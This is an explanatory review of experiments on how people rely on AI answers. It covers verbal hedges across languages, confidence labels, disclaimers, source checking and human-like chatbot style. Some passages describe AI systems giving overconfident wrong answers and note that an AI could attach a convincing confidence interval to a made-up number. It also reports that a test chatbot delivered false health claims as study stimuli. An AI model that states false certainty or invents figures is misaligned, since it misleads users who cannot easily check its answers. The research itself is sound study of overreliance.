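A single confident error had no clear effect on bets. After five or more errors, people kept betting less, even though their judgement of which answers to believe partly recovered. The group that saw five errors ended up judging answers almost as well as the group that saw none, but still bet about 1.5 cents less per question.

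Underconfidence reduced bets less than overconfidence did, but it still lowered earnings. Participants went on to earn about 4.2 cents per question after underconfident answers and 4.0 cents after overconfident ones, compared with 5.2 cents when every answer was calibrated. Zhou and colleagues' finding of near-complete recovery from underconfidence may therefore be too optimistic.

In both experiments, the AI's overconfidence first led people to accept wrong answers and later made them worse at using good ones. The second effect depends on feedback, which players got after every question in both games. Outside a game, people often don't find out that an answer was wrong, so they may keep believing a confident system for much longer.

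### Longer explanations and the reader's confidence

The people in these games had little to judge by except a marker or a percentage. Chatbots usually explain their answers, but Steyvers and colleagues found that explanations hardly helped people notice mistakes. Their 301 participants each judged 40 answers. For answers with ordinary explanations, the models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, meaning that a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about three times in four. The participants' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance.

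The researchers found no evidence that people who thought they knew a topic well did better. For answers from GPT-3.5, those who rated their expertise above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for everyone else.

The researchers then had the models write explanations of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version and 34 for the short one. The shortest version, at about nine words across the models, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made readers more confident in both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading superficially and taking length as a sign of quality.

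The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, a reason the explanations sound so sure. A model may pick its answer first and then generate text that fits it, so the explanation tends to argue for that answer even if the choice was close.

The size of the gap in this study depends partly on the questions, which the researchers chose to cover the full range of the models' confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on these questions, even if their estimates were reasonable for everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't explain why longer explanations raised people's confidence, because each question appeared equally often with explanations of every length.

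Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answers, which agreed with the AI's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Matching the AI's wording to its internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate, but it didn't improve their answers. They had a better idea of which AI answers to doubt, but most didn't know enough to give better ones.

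### Why more hedging in Japanese didn't lower the risk

The effect of a marker also depends on how certain the system usually sounds. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the trivia game, 50 people in each experiment played with several AI agents. They relied less on a moderately confident phrase, such as "I believe it's", when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. People also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation.

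Hedging also varies by language. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, while German and Mandarin speakers use more words that strengthen a claim. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether models follow these habits and whether readers take them into account. They gave GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted the models to say how sure they were. People who reported advanced proficiency in the language, or a classifier trained on their ratings, then classed this wording as weak, moderate or strong.

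Across the five languages, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The figures for the larger and smaller Llama models were 39% and 49%. All three models are from 2024. GPT-4o often ignored the instruction to include a marker, using one in 89% of its French answers but only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin answers. The researchers excluded answers without a marker, so the English and Mandarin error rates describe a minority of GPT-4o's answers in those languages. Newer tests of open models by Terranova and colleagues also point to an advantage for English. The models were better calibrated in English than in every other language tested except French, where the difference wasn't significant. Language still affected calibration after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

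To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language, choosing as before between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. Mandarin was left out because the models produced too few hedges in it. The researchers then multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = P(user relies | strengthener) × P(answer is wrong | strengthener)

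The product estimates how often a strongly worded answer will be both wrong and accepted.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o wrong when it used one | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, smaller Llama | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of the markers it used were hedges, yet Japanese had the highest risk of the four languages. The same people relied on answers more in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty, including when the AI hedged. Rathi and colleagues suggest this is because readers treat hedges as a manner of speaking where they are routine, and so discount the warning.

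The risk score can't show whether more hedging helps, because it covers only the answers that contain a strengthener. A model could halve the number of strongly worded answers and keep the same score. A full estimate would also include how often each kind of marker appears and how often people accept wrong answers that are hedged. The firmer finding is that the same people took hedges less seriously in Japanese.

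This doesn't contradict Terranova and colleagues' finding that Japanese speakers gave lower values than others to the most certain phrases, because those speakers were rating how sure the AI seemed, not deciding whether to rely on it.

### What happens to "I don't know" when AI advice is available

The experiments above all gave people an AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) compared people who had an AI with people who didn't. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them.

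The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, would almost always be wrong. If its advice had been good, it would have been sensible for people to follow it and say "I don't know" less often. People could question the AI live in the first experiment, while in the others they saw one of three stored replies per question. The table shows the share of questions people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

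| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | Stored, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | Stored, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | Stored, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Stored, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The drop from 44% to 3% was the largest of the five, but "I don't know" answers almost disappeared in all of them. The starting point in experiment 2 may have been low because it asked people to rate their confidence after every answer, which could have encouraged them to guess. Their average confidence rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

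Accuracy fell as confidence rose. Across the groups with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

Participants in the AI groups seem to have copied most of the replies they saw. By the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 stored replies was correct (a green turtle), and another would have counted as correct if the participant shortened "white uniforms with dark blue trim" to "white". Someone who copied every reply would therefore get roughly 6% to 11% right, which is about what the AI groups scored.

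Experiments 2 to 4 also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Experiment 3 repeated this rule before every question. With these payments, people with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the payments. They declined 8% of the time rather than 2%, and got 16% right rather than 11%. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same rule. At these rates, the average participant would lose about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

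The questions were selected to make the AI fail, so the results don't show whether AI makes people less accurate overall. People who copy an AI are about as accurate as it is, so any model that was right much more than 27.5% of the time on these questions would have helped them. Current models might have helped, because when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues also say it is unknown whether "I don't know" answers would decline as much with an AI that is usually right.

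### Tone or the mere presence of an answer?

Across these studies, people were poor at recognising a wrong answer when its wording contained no warning. Answers also seem to convince people without claiming certainty. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on plain statements almost as often as on statements that expressed certainty, and the stored replies in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments were nearly all plain statements with invented details, such as the model year of a car.

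The strongest evidence that tone affects reliance comes from Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, where changing only the wording moved reliance from 10% to almost 90%. But participants saw no answer, so they had only the wording to judge by, and they could always choose to look the answer up. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study saw whole answers and had to pick one of the options. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time, even though many of the explanations they read began with "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure". Tone changed what they believed about the answer, but it had less influence on what they chose when they had no better source.

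On the film questions, people could always decline to answer without penalty. They almost entirely stopped declining when they saw advice, even if they hadn't asked for it. This suggests that seeing an answer has a large effect by itself. But none of the groups saw the same wrong advice with a hedge, so the experiments can't separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of that answer sounding sure. Some ways of showing doubt may not help, either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more, without making them better at finding its errors.

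Most likely, a plain answer is persuasive enough without words that express certainty, and a clear hedge makes it less persuasive mainly when people have another source to consult. To test this directly, researchers could repeat the film experiment with an additional group that sees the same wrong answers introduced by "I'm not sure, but".

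## Does hedging help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, showed people the same AI answers, half of them wrong, with and without hedges. People who saw hedges that began with "I'm" were more accurate than people who saw only plain statements. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The higher accuracy therefore can't have come from people using the hedges to spot wrong answers.

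### Random hedges on medical answers

The 404 US participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that few laypeople could answer and that couldn't be answered immediately with a search engine. Participants could use any source. Most also saw an answer from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose text came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, with links to sources. One group saw only plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers began instead with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

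| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right answer when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

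(The percentages are estimates from statistical models, so the third and fourth rows don't average exactly to the second.)

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised people's accuracy, and both differences from the plain group were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges changed both by about half as much, and those changes could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. People who saw first-person hedges accepted about 52% of wrong answers, compared with 67% in the plain group, and they accepted right answers just as often.

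Even so, people without AI did best. They were also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question against 2.1 in the plain group. They reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the plain group. The AI had mostly replaced web searches that would have served people better, and hedging made up most of the difference.

The two kinds of hedge also seem to have worked differently. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, so the hedge affected the particular answer it came with. In the first-person group, the gap was smaller (79.5% against 73.4%) and not significant, but "I'm not sure" apparently made people warier of the whole system, including answers with no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in this group still got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal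 group and 33.0% in the plain group.

Participants' comments support the same interpretation. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limits of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question. The breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory, with just over 90 people in each hedging group, so this interpretation is plausible but not established. If it holds, impersonal hedges would be better for marking individual answers as uncertain, despite their weaker overall effect.

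Accounts of this study also differ depending on which comparison they use. Poelitz and colleagues say it showed that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Accuracy did improve between groups, but their description is true within each hedging group. For example, people who saw first-person hedges were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedged answer and 73.6% of the others, which isn't a significant difference.

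### Why random hedges raised accuracy

Suppose a user follows the AI on a share f of questions and otherwise relies on their own judgement or research. If the AI is right with probability r and the user's alternative with probability s, then

accuracy = f·r + (1 − f)·s

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, s was about 0.74, the accuracy of people who had no AI but could search the web. Suppose random hedges lower f from 0.8 to 0.7. If the AI is right half the time, as it was there, accuracy changes from

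0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.548

to

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.572

which is a gain of 2.4 percentage points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same hedges lower accuracy from 0.908 to 0.887, a loss of 2.1 points. The change always equals the drop in f multiplied by (s − r). Random hedges therefore help only when the AI is less accurate than whatever the user would do instead. The researchers had chosen the questions so that this AI would be wrong half the time. On questions where a chatbot is nearly always right, the same "I'm not sure, but" would do harm.

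But less reliance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The share of people who agree with the AI overstates f, because some would have reached the same answer alone, as the no-AI group did 58.4% of the time. After correcting for this, f comes to about 0.54 in the plain group, where agreement was 80.9%, and about 0.39 in the group that saw first-person hedges, where agreement was 74.8%. The formula then predicts a gain of 0.15 × 0.24, or 3.6 points, but the actual gain was 8.9 points.

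The rest may be due to chance, or to people checking hedged answers more often. Checking, unlike random hedging, separates right answers from wrong ones. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

The same arithmetic applies to a warning on every answer. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment in 2024. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder to check it. The students first answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. On average, their marks fell by a tenth of the available mark after revision, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Among students who saw the reminders, 42% left their first answer unchanged, compared with 36% of the others. Bo and colleagues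 conclude that such disclaimers may reduce overreliance. That was useful here because the tutor's advice was making answers worse, but a student with a good tutor would do worse by ignoring its advice.

Stronger warnings can lower trust further. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared several messages about the risks of using LLMs for health information with a generic disclaimer. People who saw the risk messages were generally less comfortable relying on an LLM instead of a traditional search engine. Whether their decisions would be better depends on whether the LLM or the search engine is more accurate for their question.

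### Hedges that track errors

Hedges help much more when they fall on wrong answers. Under the formula, each hedge changes expected accuracy by the drop in f multiplied by (s − r), where r is now the AI's accuracy on the hedged answers alone. A hedge is worth adding if those answers are right less often than the user's alternative.

A hypothetical AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges 20 of the 100. Users follow 90% of its unhedged answers and 40% of its hedged ones. When they don't follow it, they are right 74% of the time.

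| Where the 20 hedges fall | Answers users get right, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No hedges | 79.4 |
| At random: 16 on right answers, 4 on wrong ones | 78.8 |
| 8 on right answers, 12 on wrong ones | 82.8 |
| All 20 on wrong answers | 86.8 |

Users follow the AI 80% of the time in all three rows with hedges, so an experiment that measured only reliance would show no difference among them. When hedges track errors at least moderately well, users get more answers right than either they or the AI would alone.

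The example overstates the benefit of hedging because it assumes that people do as well on the questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. Questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. In Kim and colleagues' study, the group without AI correctly answered 77.9% of the questions the AI got right and 64.7% of those it got wrong. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rejected more of an AI's low-confidence recommendations but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

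When hedges mark errors perfectly, people use them well, as Zhou and colleagues' trivia players did in the calibrated setting. Getting a real system to hedge in the right places is difficult. In one condition of their puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues placed hedges according to the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, which detected errors barely better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). People still deferred to the hedges, but their decisions didn't improve, and the researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

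Their other tests suggest why the signal was so weak. As instructions became vaguer, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose with it. But when the set included pieces easily confused with the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and stated uncertainty barely changed. A hedge based on that estimate would warn users about vague instructions but miss most mix-ups between similar pieces.

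*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also found that showing uncertainty didn't reliably improve accuracy, on medical questions like those Kim and colleagues used. Its 192 participants saw answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, and others saw individual words shaded to show uncertainty. The scores came from the model itself, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers where the scores worked well. Scores for each step made people search the web and open links less often, but didn't make them agree with the AI more. Those participants may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Harder questions leave less room for improvement, so the study doesn't rule out that the same displays would help on easier ones.

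### Confidence labels and percentages

A chatbot can also show its confidence next to the answer instead of in its wording. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several such designs on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the screenshot also had a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree", or nothing extra.

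On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence labels were unrelated to correctness but affected ratings as much as correctness did, though both effects were small. A high-confidence label had about the same effect on right and wrong answers.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, people trusted right answers far more than wrong ones, and the type of indicator they had seen no longer made a detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against confidence labels, because someone who knows the correct answer no longer needs one, and chatbot users usually don't know the answer. A more serious limitation is that participants rated a stranger's conversation and never had to act on the answer.

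The confidence indicator still made one difference after the reveal. Trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. Some of that difference is presumably because the high-confidence group started with more trust, but it is consistent with the betting experiments of Dhuliawala and colleagues, where confident errors did lasting damage to trust.

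Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who disagreed about what a percentage like 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to. A high percentage would make a reader like her less likely to check the answer, and hedges were useful in Kim and colleagues' study because they led people to check.

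In the researchers' survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers.

### Stated confidence against a track record

When people also know how accurate a system has been, its stated confidence has less influence on what they do. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), 1,224 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see each other again. After making each prediction, they saw a machine learning model's prediction and its confidence, and could then change their own. The model was a conventional classifier, not a chatbot.

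The groups differed in three ways. The model's confidence was always between 50% and 80%, or always between 80% and 100%. The researchers told participants that its accuracy on past data was 60% or 90%. After 20 predictions, participants learned that the model had got 55% or 95% of them right. The table shows the effect of each higher value on the next 20 predictions, in standard deviations.

| Effect on | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
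|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the model's predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Switching to the model's prediction | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | No clear effect | 0.77 |

Higher model confidence made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but it didn't make them follow the model more. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch to the model's prediction only once their belief that it's right passes some threshold. They also note that participants gave their beliefs on the same 0-to-1 scale as the model's confidence, so participants may have anchored on the model's number.

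The experiment compared people who saw a consistently confident model with people who saw a consistently less confident one. It didn't test whether people follow a single model's surer predictions more than its less sure ones, and hedges are useful only if they do. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people ignore hedges on individual answers. The result does suggest that confident wording can't make up for a chatbot's poor accuracy if users know how accurate it is, but most chatbot users have no accuracy figure for the questions they ask.

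In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (2022), people chose between the advice of two human advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy to different degrees. The more confident adviser had more influence only when that adviser was also well calibrated. The researchers had expected participants to correct fully for the difference in calibration, but they didn't. People seem able to learn roughly whose confidence reflects accuracy, given enough experience with each source.

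### Do hedges make people check sources?

If hedges help largely by prompting people to check answers, links to sources should make them more useful. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) tested this combination on six people. The participants saw answers to obscure quiz questions, each with a source that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Half of the answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants could open the source but couldn't search elsewhere.

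People opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they adopted 58% of answers when the source supported them and 16% when it was unrelated. Across all answers, checked or not, hedging lowered adoption from 60% to 50% when the source was unrelated and from 63% to 57% when it supported the answer.

A study of six people can't settle much, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who didn't open the source adopted nearly all of the answers with an unrelated source but only about 60% of those with a matching source, and nothing in the study's design explains that gap. The researchers report how often people adopted answers, but not how often the adopted answers were right.

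The evidence from Kim and colleagues' much larger experiment is mixed. Hedged answers led people to report more web searching, at least in the first-person group, but did not lead them to open the AI's links more often. People in the three AI groups clicked at least one link on roughly a third of the questions, with no significant difference between the groups, but said they had used the linked sources on about twice as many. Some may have read only the links' titles. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

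Warren and colleagues cite a study in which checking sources made people better at judging when to rely on an AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Warren and colleagues' own interviewees preferred an excerpt of the relevant passage to a bare link because it made checking quicker. One said she wouldn't check at all if she was in a rush.

### What people dislike about uncertain advice

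In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91, while impersonal hedges barely changed it. Research on human advisers also suggests that people object less to uncertainty than to some ways of expressing it.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of an adviser. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark them down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was the word "probably" from an otherwise confident adviser. When participants had to choose between two advisers, most preferred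 the one whose advice included uncertainty.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one of their studies, participants favoured the adviser's forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, though not every difference was significant. So an interval can make advice more persuasive. This is good if the advice is sound and the interval reflects the real uncertainty, but an AI could also produce a convincing interval for a number it had made up.

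Much the same seems true of published statistics. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested the common assumption that admitting uncertainty makes the public trust a source less. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, giving the uncertainty as numbers made people less confident in the statistic, as it should, but didn't make them lose trust in its source.

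People hold "I'm not sure" against an adviser but not "between 40 and 60", perhaps because the first describes the speaker and the second describes the thing in question. This may also be why Kim and colleagues' participants were less keen to use an AI that talked about its own doubt. But the comparison with human advisers is limited. Nobody can know the result of next week's match, so giving a range is a sign of competence. Someone does know the answer to a factual medical question, so a chatbot that gives an answer a 60% probability is revealing a gap in its own knowledge, however impersonal the wording.

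Researchers also disagree about how the first person affects claims of certainty. Kim and colleagues worry that "I'm certain" could increase overreliance, because earlier research found first-person messages more engaging. The title of a 2024 paper in *Cognition*, *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”*, suggests the opposite. If that finding carries over to chatbots, the first person weakens a claim whether it expresses certainty or doubt.

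In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee reported an experiment in which 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing which words on a board a clue refers to, with help from an AI that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of how accurate the AI was. The performance result is puzzling because players should do best by following an accurate assistant closely and mostly ignoring a poor one. Moderate wording may have kept them thinking about the clue themselves. But if developers gave every answer the same moderate hedge because users liked it, users would be unable to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

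## Does a human-like style make people trust AI more, and does it make the AI less accurate?

A human-like style makes a chatbot seem more like a person, but a large experiment in six countries found no overall increase in trust. However, in two experiments published in 2026, people were more willing to believe or accept false answers from a friendly, conversational chatbot. Training a model to be warm can also make its answers less accurate, though researchers disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the warmth itself.

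### How human-like cues could create trust

According to a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, a few human-like cues are enough to make people respond to a machine as they would to a person. Someone who assumes that a friendly human adviser means well and knows the subject may then assume the same of a friendly chatbot. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* distinguishes two kinds of trust that could result. Cognitive trust is the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, and affective trust is the feeling that the adviser cares.

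Human-like cues could also remove a reason to doubt a chatbot. *Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, describes a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A chatbot that responds to exactly what the user said doesn't fit this belief, so the user may be less wary of it.

Other theories predict less trust. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) mentions the uncanny valley, the unease people feel when something is almost human. It also describes a theory that people respond less strongly to a partner they know is a machine, however realistic its behaviour. And in a field such as finance, a chatty adviser may look unprofessional.

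Human-like design can cause overreliance only if its cues make the system seem more human, that impression increases trust, and the extra trust leads people to accept answers they would otherwise have rejected. Most experiments test only some of these steps.

### Human-like design in six countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and two colleagues, all then at Google Research, first asked users what makes a chatbot seem human. They had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, morality or consciousness.

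The researchers then built four versions of the chatbot and assigned each of 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of them. They varied two sets of features:

- **Design.** The human-like version had a human emoji and a first name such as Alex, wrote informally, and varied its speed and the length of its replies.
- **Sociability.** The sociable version showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

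All participants knew they were talking to an AI. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, the design features raised ratings by 0.204, the sociable features by 0.181, and both together by 0.386, about the sum of the two. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence didn't change significantly.

The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using a game with real rewards in which people chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the study was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.2. But people wrote 0.25 standard deviations more to the most human-like version, perhaps partly because it wrote more to them.

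This is good evidence that human-like design doesn't automatically create trust. But entrusting points to a chatbot mainly shows whether people expect it to treat them fairly, not whether they would accept its answer to a medical question. The participants also talked with it about food for a few minutes and received no advice to act on.

The averages may hide differences between countries. Human-like features made Brazilians report more trust in AI, write more, and see the AI more as a friend. Japanese participants who got the human-like design without the sociable features reported less trust and less desire to use the AI again.

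The researchers rightly call these comparisons exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country. Six countries, three human-like versions and six outcomes make 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. In Egypt, India and Japan, even the most human-like version didn't significantly raise ratings of human-likeness, so the Japanese participants may have disliked something else about the design.

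### Why a human name and photo did so little

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* tested individual cues on 1,256 people who asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest. The adviser had eight designs, each combining a human-like or machine-like name, picture and writing style. The human-like style included small talk, a friendly tone and dots that suggested thinking.

Human-like writing made the adviser seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. A human photo added 0.20 points, though that result was borderline. Calling the adviser "David" instead of "bot#156" made almost no difference (0.01 points). An adviser with David's name and photo but machine-like writing scored slightly lower than the fully machine-like one, but the gap was too small to mean much. Differences among the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human the adviser seemed.

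None of the designs significantly changed trust. Yet people who saw the adviser as more human also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Both results can be true, as a rough calculation shows. The fully human-like design raised perceived human-likeness by 0.35 standard deviations compared with the fully machine-like one. If seeming human really causes trust, cognitive trust should rise by about

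0.35 × 0.39 ≈ 0.14

standard deviations. With 157 people per design, a difference between two designs would have to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, so the experiment would usually miss an effect of this size. But the correlation may also run the other way, since people who like and trust an adviser may rate it as more human for that reason.

People who said they knew a lot about finance were less swayed by human-likeness, and those among them who saw the adviser as more human rated its recommendation as somewhat riskier. Among people with little financial knowledge, those who saw the adviser as more human tended to have more cognitive trust in it, and those with more cognitive trust tended to see less risk. If the link is causal, human-like design most influences the people least able to check the advice.

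### Warmth, competence and trust

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's abilities as well as its style. Each of 115 people had 18 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand them). The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the lowest and highest level of each trait.

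| Trait | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem human, but competence increased trust the most. The exact ratio means little because it depends on how incompetent the researchers made the weakest version. Most participants were students or other young adults, and the average age was 21.

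Warmth increased trust somewhat here, unlike in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment. But nearly all of the gain came between minimal and medium warmth, and going from medium to maximal made no clear difference. If an ordinary chatbot is already at the medium level, making it warmer may not increase trust.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues pooled results from 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial agent that performed equally well. The agents included robots, virtual characters and chatbots. People treated the artificial agents less generously and less morally than human partners, and considered them less competent, less likeable and less responsible for their actions, but the researchers found no significant difference in trust. The evidence for equal trust was strong in studies that measured behaviour and ambiguous in those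 that used questionnaires.

People therefore seem to apply only some of their human expectations to machines. They will depend on a machine that does the job as well as a person, without thinking of it as a person. This also suggests that human-like design can raise behavioural trust only slightly, at least when people can see how well the machine performs. However, the pooled studies compared machines with people and did not test whether human-like machines are trusted more than plain ones.

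### Friendly delivery of wrong answers

Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's conversational style affects how credible people find its false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and had each person send it one prompt from a list. The assistant replied with false information in a more or a less conversational style. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible in the more conversational style. That style also weakened the negative machine heuristic, as the theory predicts.

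The researchers also varied what help people had in checking the answer. Some had none, some saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some could press a button to check it, and some had to press the button before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. When pressing it was optional, nearly half did.

People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. A compulsory check avoids this problem because it includes everyone. But the information was always false, so the experiment can't show whether checking helped people tell true answers from false ones or only made them more suspicious.

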